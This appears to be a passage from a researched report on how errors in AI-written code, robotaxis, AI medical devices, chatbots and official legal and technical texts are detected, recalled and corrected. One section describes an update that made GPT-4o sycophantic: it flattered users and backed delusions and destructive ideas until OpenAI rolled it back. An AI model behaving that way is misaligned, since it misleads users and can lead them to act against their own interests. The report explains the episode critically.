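The tracker starts from a published fix and searches the project's version history for the earlier change that introduced the flaw. It then checks whether that change has the signature of an AI coding tool, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. Finally, a language model assesses whether the change really caused the flaw.

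Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the tracker linked 78 flaws to AI-written code, out of 46,831 security advisories. That is 0.17%, but only 24% of the advisories had a fix the tracker could follow, and the share among those is about 0.7%. The monthly number of these flaws rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

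These numbers are certainly too low, because many AI tools leave no signature and developers can remove the signatures that others leave. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, cited OpenClaw, an AI assistant program that seems to be largely AI-written and has more than 300 advisories. The team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them. Zhao estimated the true total at five to ten times the tracker's count, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. That would be between 390 and 780 flaws, still under 2% of the advisories. The estimate relies on projects like OpenClaw, which may not be typical.

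AI-written code is also recent, and recent code has few CVEs because people haven't had long to search it. A low count in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound. Recent papers have few retractions for a similar reason, since complaints take years.

Direct tests avoid that problem, but their results differ. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and newer models did no better. The paper doesn't give a failure rate for human programmers on the same tasks. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran a scanning program on 675 AI-written changes that dealt with security. The program found at least one new weakness in 15.4% of them, which is a good reason to check AI-written fixes before installing them.

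*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) provides the most useful comparison because it matched AI-written code with similar code by people. A scanning program raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 and 0.52. Results varied by programming language, and AI did worse in C, which is used for much of the world's basic software. Alerts can be false alarms, but these probably affect both kinds of code.

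If serious flaws are about equally dense in both, their number will grow with the amount of code that AI helps people write. Most of them will never get a CVE number, which is meant to let many users of the same product know that they need to update. If a company writes a tool for its own staff, nobody else has a copy to update, and a website's owner can fix a flaw for everyone at once. Google's researchers note that cloud providers often repair AI-found flaws this way without requesting a number. Short-lived programs are even less likely to get one, because their authors may abandon them before anyone has looked for flaws.

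Such programs may have a great many flaws. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) collected 9,041 vibe-coded applications, examined 200 that were publicly available online and confirmed 1,186 flaws in them, or about six each. These 200 alone had 15 times as many flaws as the tracker had linked to AI in almost 11 months, which shows how much the CVE list leaves out. It doesn't show that people would have written safer applications. If the owner of such an application doesn't look for its flaws, there is usually no maintainer to receive a report, no entry for a scanner to read and no patch to install.

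## Recalls of medical devices, automated vehicles and chatbot models

A car or a heart monitor has a known manufacturer with a legal duty to deal with its defects, whereas an abandoned web application may have nobody to repair it. In a recall, the manufacturer formally corrects a defect in products it has already released, often by repairing or updating them where they are instead of taking them back. Most recalls are nominally voluntary, but a regulator can usually order one if the manufacturer refuses.

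When identical cars share a software defect, a single update can repair them all, and writing that update costs about the same for 30,000 cars as for 3,000. Flawed news stories each contain different errors, so someone has to find, check and fix each error separately.

More copies also make a shared defect easier to detect, because only one incident has to reach somebody who can act on it. If people report each incident with probability p, independently of the others, then:

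**chance of at least one report after n incidents = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

If people report 1% of incidents, the chance of at least one report is 63% after 100 incidents and over 99% after 500. By contrast, a newspaper whose readers reported 1% of its errors would never correct more than about 1% of them, however much it published. The drawback for recalls is that, on average, about 100 incidents would happen before the first report. Even many incidents may produce no report if people don't recognise them as faults, because the reporting rate is then close to zero.

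### A software recall, step by step

American carmakers file recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gave an unusually clear chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, as the law requires, but sometimes drove on while the lights were still flashing.

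Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. The feature predated the release and, by Waymo's account, had not caused this behaviour before.

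Waymo put the release into wide use in mid-September. On 22 September, its monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. The news media reported that a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus the same day, while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October based on that one report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says there had probably been earlier incidents, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

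Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such incidents. On 30 October the company decided not to wait for its next regular release, and between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. Installation took 12 of the 56 days between the first known incident and the end of the process. Waymo owns all its cars, so unlike a software company releasing a patch, it didn't have to persuade anyone to install the update.

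Waymo decided to conduct a recall on 2 December, two weeks after it had updated the last car. The recall therefore repaired no cars, but it put the cause and the dates on the public record. A company that can update its products remotely may be tempted to skip the recall, much as newspapers quietly delete mistakes from their websites. Recall counts would then miss some corrections as well as undetected errors.

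### Cars that kept passing buses

The update did not stop the violations. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 of them and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In a 24 November email published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it would do so and whether it had a fix. The district told NHTSA that five incidents had happened in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars might not have had the update yet, since the rollout took until 17 November, but that can't explain the later violations. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, as Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass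 School Buses*.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board, gives a preliminary account. On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, passed the same bus. The November update may have worked as intended but been irrelevant to this incident.

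In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier recall was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

That may be less bad than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, while nearly a year passed between the update and the query. Most incidents could fall in the longer period even if they had become several times rarer. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because the totals are confidential in NHTSA's file, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing. Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March. If that is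 right, later changes may have worked better than the first one, although a violation can lead to a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

Waymo had similar trouble on freeways. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents and by 29 June had updated every car capable of driverless operation. In November a California regulator barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways over a series of incidents in construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed another recall for cars that enter closed freeway lanes. It was still working on a remedy when it announced that recall, according to Claims Journal's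 *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

Waymo filed a second recall the same day, concerning police officers directing traffic by hand, and had completed the update for it before filing. The two recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

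Replacing a cracked brake part removes the cause of the problem. When driving software takes a car past school buses, the behavior can have many causes, including a human assistant's mistake, and an update removes only the causes that engineers have found. The update reaches every car within days, but the release that introduced the fault spread just as quickly.

A company can restrict what its automated cars do more quickly than it can repair them. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it changed its maps and tightened its weather limits before it had a permanent fix. NHTSA accepted this as an interim measure but told Waymo to amend its report to describe the permanent fix. A company can keep every car away from a known danger if it operates the whole fleet, but it can only advise the owners of cars it has sold.

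### AI in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices now on the market, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. More than three quarters are for radiology. Most devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but doesn't require a trial on patients.

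Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. The study counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one recall event, for a total of 182. Of these events, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

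The study estimates that 96.6% of devices went a year without a recall and 91.8% went five years, so the 43% figure doesn't mean that 43% of the devices failed in their first year. Recalls are uncommon but tend to come early, which suggests that many of the faults could have been found before clearance. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the largest category, with 109 events covering about 935,000 units.

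These corrections took far longer than Waymo's. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recall events were unresolved, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. A recall can stay officially open after the manufacturer has repaired most of the units, so these figures probably overstate how many devices were still faulty. Hospitals and clinics own much of this equipment, so the manufacturer needs their cooperation to correct it.

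The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units, so their defects are more likely to be noticed. The analysis adjusted for medical specialty and year of clearance but not for the number of units in use.

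A follow-up study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found weaker evidence for the link with validation. It examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
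| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

In the raw figures, devices without a study were three times as likely to have a recall, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. After adjustment, the estimated rate of recall for devices with no information about a study was 1.39 times that of devices with one, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. The researchers still count this as an increased risk because they set their threshold at an 80% probability. Better testing before release probably prevents some recalls, but 43 recalled devices are too few to show how many.

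The type of device mattered more. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone programs. Hardware can break in more ways, which may fully explain the difference. But the maker of a standalone program can also fix a fault in the next update without calling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues say their study had to leave out such updates.

### Wrong readings that nobody reports

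The FDA learns of many device problems through adverse-event reports, which go into a public database called MAUDE. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, manufacturers, distributors and the facilities that use a device must report suspected problems, while reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. Manufacturers and the FDA monitor the reports for faults that need correcting, and a recall can follow.

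The reports don't account for all recalls. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE or safety notice from regulators in 18 European countries. The manufacturers may have found those faults themselves or heard about them directly from customers. The researchers matched records by the names of devices and manufacturers, so they may also have missed some matches.

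An AI system's mistakes are especially likely to go unreported. Suppose a program that helps radiologists read mammograms misses a tumour, and the radiologist misses it too. When another doctor finds the tumour a year later, that doctor has little reason to check the program's output. Anyone who does check will see that a radiologist signed the report, and may attribute the mistake to human error.

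Even a doctor who blames the program for a missed tumour may have nothing to report. A program that detects 90% of tumours misses 10% when it is working as designed, so one missed tumour isn't evidence of a defect. To find out that the program now misses 20%, or does badly on patients unlike those in its training data, somebody would have to audit it by comparing hundreds of readings with later diagnoses. Adverse-event reporting relies on complaints and doesn't include such audits.

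Ren and colleagues found reports of problems with a device's output for only 26 of the 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled ten of those 26, compared with 33 of the other 877. Such reports may therefore be a useful, though rare, warning. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined MAUDE reports on AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and found much of the information missing, vague or misleading. The most significant risks of AI devices, such as unrepresentative training data, did not appear in the reports.

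### Five days of flattery from ChatGPT

Chatbot faults can be easier to notice, because millions of people talk to the same model and compare their experiences. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users widely reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

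OpenAI described its response in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It finished the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday had concluded from the feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, compared with 56 for Waymo's school bus fault.

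OpenAI could act this quickly partly because it had an earlier version to restore. A company can do that without knowing what is wrong with the new model, and OpenAI was still working out the causes after the rollback. It suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had combined badly. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Waymo's fault had also come from a change that interacted badly with another part of the system. Such faults are hard to catch by testing each change separately.

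The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but users who enjoy flattery are poor judges of whether a model flatters too much. None of the required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test results were good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

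The rollback changed only future answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. Not all of them would have used the faulty version, but those who did had already read its answers, and some may have acted on its encouragement, for example by quitting a job or stopping medication. OpenAI's post-mortem describes many changes to testing and release, but no plan to tell users which of their conversations had involved the faulty version, whereas car owners normally get a letter about a recall. OpenAI had not prominently announced the update to users either, because it had expected the effects to be subtle.

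OpenAI knew when the faulty version was running, so at least in principle it could have warned users by marking the affected conversations in their chat histories. Deciding which answers were harmful would have been much harder, since most were probably fine and the bad ones depended on what the user had asked. Replacing the identical copies of the model was easy, unlike in the usual recall, but each copy had produced many different answers, and correcting those would have meant checking them one at a time.

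OpenAI itself decided to withdraw the update. In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act also allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and Article 101 provides for fines if the provider doesn't comply. The Act's original timetable brought these powers into effect in August 2026. They are better suited to a company that refuses to act than to a fault that needs fixing within days, because the Commission has to establish that the measure is necessary.

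A recall order would also be hard to carry out for a model that people can download. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because it ran on computers the company controlled. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a better version and take down the old one, but people who already have a copy can keep using, modifying and sharing it.

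## Official errata and retractions that do not reach later copies

Laws, technical standards and scientific papers spread much as downloadable models do. People save them, repost them and train AI systems on them, and the publisher can't recall those copies. It can only issue a correction and hope that people with the old text find it. EU law and Internet standards are well suited to measuring how often people do, because their corrections follow a fixed format that a program can search for.

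### How the two systems correct a text

The EU publishes its laws in 24 languages, and all versions have equal legal force. According to Biel and Pytel's *Corrigenda of EU Legislative Acts as an Indicator of Quality Assurance Failures* (2021), a member state, an EU institution or a company that finds a mistake can ask the institution in charge of the act for a corrigendum. A corrigendum lists the wrong words after "for" and the right ones after "read". One entry in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Regulation (EC) No 1360/2002* only restores a missing circumflex in a French term.

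Other corrigenda change what the law requires, usually to fix a translation error. The Commission regards corrigenda as retroactive, so someone who followed the published text may turn out to have broken the law. The original publication stays unchanged, so someone who reads only that version won't see the corrected wording, which is the one that applies. The official database, EUR-Lex, offers consolidated versions that merge an act with its amendments and corrections, but according to EUR-Lex's *Consolidation*, these have no legal effect.

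The Commission calculates its correction rate by dividing the number of translations it corrects in a year by the number it produced in that year and the previous two. The rate was 0.42% in 2015, and the target for 2020 was below 0.5%. As with NPR's target, a department can meet this one by finding fewer errors as well as by making fewer. Biel and Pytel found ten corrigenda to the Polish versions of one important type of regulation in 2004–2006 and 82 in 2015–2017, even though Polish translations were notoriously poor around the time Poland joined the EU in 2004.

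Internet standards appear in numbered documents called RFCs. Anyone can report an error through a web form, giving the original wording and a proposed correction. The report goes online immediately, marked as unverified. The body responsible for the document then verifies the report, rejects it or holds it for a future revision. According to *Current Process for Handling RFC Errata Reports* (Russo and Mahoney, 2026), the list of errata began in 2000 to stop readers from reporting the same typos repeatedly. The documents turned out to have far more errors than anyone had expected, and about half of the reports concern technical content.

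### What reached the training data

In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (October 2026), Sébastien Gracia tested whether official corrections had reached four public datasets used to train language models. Gracia preregistered the study, writing down the method and predictions for each step before running it.

For EU law, Gracia used corrigenda that fix only the French, Italian or English version of an act, and searched for each faulty passage in EurlexResources, a legal training dataset. Gracia could distinguish the wrong wording from the right wording in this search for 2,082 corrections. Gracia also searched two collections of web pages for faulty passages from EU acts and RFCs.

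| Where Gracia searched | Corrections searched | Wrong text still there |
|---|---|---|
| EU acts in the legal dataset | 2,082 | 1,989 (95.5%) |
| EU acts on French and Italian web pages | 1,764 | at least 124 (7.0%) |
| RFCs in a sample of English web pages | 2,321 | at least 60 (2.6%) |

The 95.5% figure is less surprising given that EurlexResources holds acts as the EU first published them, and that Gracia found no corrigenda in the files checked. The builders of EurlexResources seem to have left out corrections altogether, so the figure doesn't measure how well corrections spread when someone tries to include them.

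The web figures are minimums, and the RFC sample covers only about one page in 150 of the English collection it comes from. The RFC result also depends on the date used for the correction. Gracia counted pages collected more than a month after someone reported the error, but counting from the last update to the erratum leaves only two of the 60. Some of these errors could break software. One RFC gives a message field's number as 51 instead of 53, and a program that used the wrong number would look in the wrong place.

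Many corrections to EU law are serious too. In a random sample of 100 corrections from the legal dataset, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope was the most debatable category, and without it the number falls to 20. Twenty-one of the 46 corrected acts that are still in force.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/15/EC* (2002) covers the working time of drivers and other mobile workers in road transport. The French version required employers to keep working-time records for "at least one year". A corrigendum changed this to "at least two years", the period that Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, also gives in its English summary. The directive is still in force, and the one-year version is still in the legal dataset and on the web.

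A French haulage company that asked an AI assistant about the directive could therefore destroy its records a year too early. The risk is smaller than with an EU regulation, which applies directly. A directive takes effect through national laws, and Biel and Pytel point out that the people drafting those laws may catch a translation error.

Gracia looked for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 in peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers for training models, and found about 12,200 of them, or one in three. Gracia checked 145 of these and found that the collection didn't mention the retraction for 79%. Not all of these papers would teach a model something false. Retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of them, while others had problems such as plagiarism or duplicate publication.

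### What models do with the wrong version

Gracia then put 59 questions about serious corrections to five models (three from Mistral, one from Meta's Llama series and one from Alibaba's Qwen series) without giving them any documents. Of the 295 answers, 57% gave neither the wrong version nor the right one. The other 127 answers gave one of the two, and 57 of them (45%, with an uncertainty range of 31% to 60%) were wrong. Only one answer was some form of "I don't know." All five models wrongly described one safety test for food packaging as optional, which matches the uncorrected regulation.

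The models were wrong 45% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Gracia also showed them both passages side by side to test whether they could recognise the corrected one. They picked it 53% of the time, and naming the act didn't help. The four larger models mostly chose by position, picking the second passage in 82% to 95% of cases.

The results changed almost completely when each passage came with its date and the newer one carried the word "corrigendum". The four larger models then chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest 65%. This was an easy test, since the label nearly identifies the correct answer, but it shows that the models can use the information when they have it.

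The study doesn't prove that the wrong answers came from these datasets. Gracia compared a model before and after training on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources, expecting it to prefer the uncorrected wording more often after the training. Instead, it preferred that wording in 54.6% of pairs before and 53.0% after. The five chatbots may have learned the errors from other copies, or they may have guessed.

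There are other reasons for caution. One AI model, Claude, wrote the questions and did all the classifying and judging, and most of the checks used the same model. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review the severity ratings but used ChatGPT and Gemini instead. A law student checked the published legal examples and a few of the answers. Six control tests failed, and after one of them Gracia changed the search rule behind the 95.5%. The new rule passed its check on all 30 cases. Gracia also co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool and has applied for patents, so the company could benefit if people worry about errors in their data. Gracia does report the failed controls and wrong predictions openly. The 95.5% is probably the study's most reliable result, because a dataset without corrigenda could hardly contain many corrections.

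Language models also often fail to identify retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers, chosen because they had attracted a lot of attention online. The models, which had no web access, labelled 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. Their answers often noted only that the abstract didn't mention a retraction. When they did identify a retraction, the details they gave were usually wrong.

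The models wrongly called only about one sound paper in 1,000 retracted. They must have picked up something about the retractions in training, but it seldom led them to give a warning. Thelwall chose famous cases, which probably makes the result look better than it would for ordinary retracted papers.

### Researchers who cite retracted papers

People overlook retractions too. Gracia randomly sampled 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. The index OpenAlex listed 397 of them, and 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The one-year gap matters because a paper already in press when the retraction came out could hardly have taken it into account. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* gives a similar figure, 234 of 408 retracted documents (57%).

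Most papers receive few late citations. The median in Gracia's sample was one, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210.

Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 retracted biomedical papers with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. That fell to 0.66 times in the first year after retraction and 0.47 times in the second, a total drop of nearly two thirds. Many researchers evidently learn of retractions, or at least move on to other work.

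The number of papers that cite retracted work keeps growing. In *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, Cabanac and Weber-Boer counted 674 such biomedical papers in 2005 and 13,927 in 2024, a rise from about 0.2% to 1.4% of all biomedical papers. There are now far more retracted papers to cite, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that authors have become more careless.

Citing a retracted paper is fine if the author mentions the retraction, but few authors do. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 13,252 passages that cited biomedical papers after the year of their retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) mentioned the retraction. Acknowledgment is much more common in notorious cases. Hsiao and Schneider cite a study of Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism, which found that 72% of the paper's citations from 2011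 to 2018 acknowledged its retraction. Researchers had learned of that retraction from news coverage before they opened the paper.

Authors sometimes cite a retracted paper from a copy that carries no warning. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found a clear label on at least one public copy for only 98 of 120 retracted papers. Even a visible label may not reduce citations. In *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, papers with the word "retraction" in their titles had a median of one later citation, the same as those without it. A label on the journal's website also doesn't reach an author who saved the PDF years ago or copied the reference from someone else's list.

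Telling authors that they have cited a retracted paper doesn't achieve much either. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project that emailed the people who wrote 88 articles citing retracted papers. Forty-four replied and 11 took corrective action.

### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia should be easier to correct than a journal because anyone can edit it. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) used page histories, which record the date of each edit, to follow 833 retracted papers on 900 English-language pages. They found 1,181 citations, of which 845 needed repair. Editors had added 608 of those 845 before the retraction and 237 afterwards without warning readers.

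By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 citations and added a warning to the text for another 103. The remaining 278, about a third, were still uncorrected. The median time to correction was 3.68 years, counted from the retraction or from the day the citation appeared on the page, whichever came later. It was about seven and a half months in the physical sciences but five years in the health sciences, where a mistake could do more harm.

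This delay comes on top of the time the journal took to retract the paper. Half of the papers were retracted more than five years after publication. Editors removed or flagged 83 citations before the journals acted, and the 3.68-year figure excludes them.

Shi and colleagues count a citation as corrected only if the warning is in the main text. Wikipedia's RetractionBot automatically adds a notice to the reference list, so a reader who checks the references may see a warning about a citation that the study counts as uncorrected.

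Those notices seem to prompt human editors to act. Editors corrected citations the bot had flagged at 2.34 times the rate of unflagged ones, after adjusting for other differences. The researchers dated each flag, so citations that nobody had corrected before the bot arrived didn't distort the comparison. They still can't rule out that the bot reached pages editors were already watching more closely. The number of people who had edited a page made no clear difference, which suggests most contributors don't go back to check old references.

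### A link from each text to its correction

RetractionBot is a small example of a general remedy. Every act, standard or paper needs a stable identifier, and every correction needs a machine-readable record that identifies the text it corrects. Anyone who holds a copy can then have a program look up the identifier and replace, flag or delete the text. The program has to repeat the lookup from time to time, because new corrections may be issued later.

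The institutions that issue corrections have done much of the work needed to make them easy to find. When the EU corrected a 2023 regulation in July 2026, EUR-Lex listed the corrigendum next to the act, under an identifier that combines the act's number, the word "corrigendum" and the date. The identifier is part of the European Legislation Identifier, a system that several countries also use. The system's guidelines include update feeds, which let a program detect changes without searching the whole database.

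The RFC Editor, which publishes Internet standards, keeps all its errata reports in one data file and links to them from the web version of each document. Readers can also open a version that shows verified corrections in place. Russo and Mahoney described this system to inform a discussion about redesigning it, so it may change.

The Retraction Watch database is available through Crossref, which registers identifiers for most journals. Indexes use such data to label retracted papers, but they miss some. OpenAlex had flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample, while Mohasel Arjomandi found that PubMed had flagged only 88.8% of the retracted papers it lists. Authors cite retracted papers more often than this labelling would suggest, and many of them could have learned of the retraction with one search.

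The people who hold the copies have done less. Cabanac and Weber-Boer want publishers to check every manuscript for retracted references before publication. The same software could also check for invented references. Shi and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's editing tool should look up a paper's status when someone adds a citation. That would have caught the 237 citations that editors added after the papers were retracted, and it would have taken almost no human time. For training data, Gracia proposes a field in each document that points to its correction. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained on such labels would learn to prefer the corrected text, since Gracia put the labels in the question rather than in the training data.

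A link also works only if the copy keeps its identifier. A law firm's web page that quotes one article of a directive may not include a number that a program can recognise. Of the 124 faulty EU passages Gracia found on the web, 113 were outside EU websites. Even perfect labels can't update a model that has finished training. The model would have to look up the law for each question and check for a corrigendum before using any copy it found.

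## Estimating the errors that were never corrected

Linking a text to its correction helps only with errors that somebody has already found. Four methods from epidemiology, ecology and other fields can help estimate how many errors remain unfound. Each needs information beyond the correction count and can give a badly wrong estimate if its main assumption fails.

### Checking a random sample

The most direct method is to draw a random sample and check every item in it, including those nobody has complained about. Maier came close to this by sending newspaper stories to people named in them. Larger audits rely on software, which makes two kinds of mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of faulty items that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound items that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged items are a mixture of real errors and false positives:

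**flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)**

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models that check other models' work:

**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a checker with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 150 of 10,000 items as faulty, or 1.5%. The true share of faulty items is (0.015 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.6%, which is about 63 items. The checker caught 51 of them, and its other 99 flags, two thirds of the total, are false.

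The correction matters much less when errors are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) scanned add-on instruction packages for AI agents and flagged 26.1% as vulnerable. The scan had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, and the corrected share was 26.5%, because the missed packages and the false positives almost cancelled out. When errors are rare, even an excellent checker can produce a large share of false flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in 1,000 breaks the rules and the checker wrongly flags one sound item in 1,000, about half of its flags are false.

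The estimate for a rare error therefore depends heavily on the exact specificity. In the example with 150 flags, a specificity of 98.5% instead of 99% would reduce the estimate to zero, and 99.5% would double it to about 1.3%. An auditor would have to hand-check about 1,500 sound items to measure specificity to within half a percentage point, and still couldn't rule out either estimate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result also becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a weak checker. In an extreme case, İlter's first audit of references flagged many sound references and missed every fake, so its sensitivity was zero and the denominator was negative. No formula can produce a usable estimate from such a checker. A lack of flags can be just as uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI checker that recognised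 only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect and reported no defects in one dataset, where the true rate could have been almost anything.

Error rates measured on one kind of material may not apply to another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a checker's error rates can depend on what it reads, so rates measured on one AI agent can't in general be applied to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen formula to estimate how often two reviewers of a paper make the same point. It measured the matching program's accuracy only on pairs that included an AI review, and it calls applying the result to pairs of human reviewers "a plausible but untested assumption".

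### Planting errors to test the checker

Measuring sensitivity requires a known number of errors, which researchers usually get by planting them. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. Human experts reviewed a sample of 316 flagged mistakes and confirmed 263 (83.2%). To measure sensitivity, the team planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

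A paper can contain several mistakes, so the formula for a share doesn't apply. The equivalent for a count is:

**total errors = flags × share of flags that are right ÷ sensitivity**

That gives 4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper and 16,000 in the whole sample. Bianchi and colleagues don't make this calculation, but they say their count is probably conservative. The checker was better at finding mistakes in formulas than in text, but adjusting for each category separately lowers the result only to about 6.3. Most of the mistakes are minor.

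The weakness of planting errors is that they may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI models quickly found the first set, so Litvak replaced it with subtler errors, many of them made by deleting something. The best system then caught 71 and the worst 30. A checker's measured sensitivity therefore depends partly on how subtle the planted errors are.

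Together, the systems caught 93 of Litvak's errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement about whether the researchers had reported all their measures. Litvak considers scaling up the number of errors found of each type to account for those missed, so that each find would count as ten if the systems catch that type 10% of the time. But this fails for any type they never catch, because there are no finds to scale up.

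### Subtracting the level before AI

An audit that runs the same checker on old and new material can avoid some of these problems:

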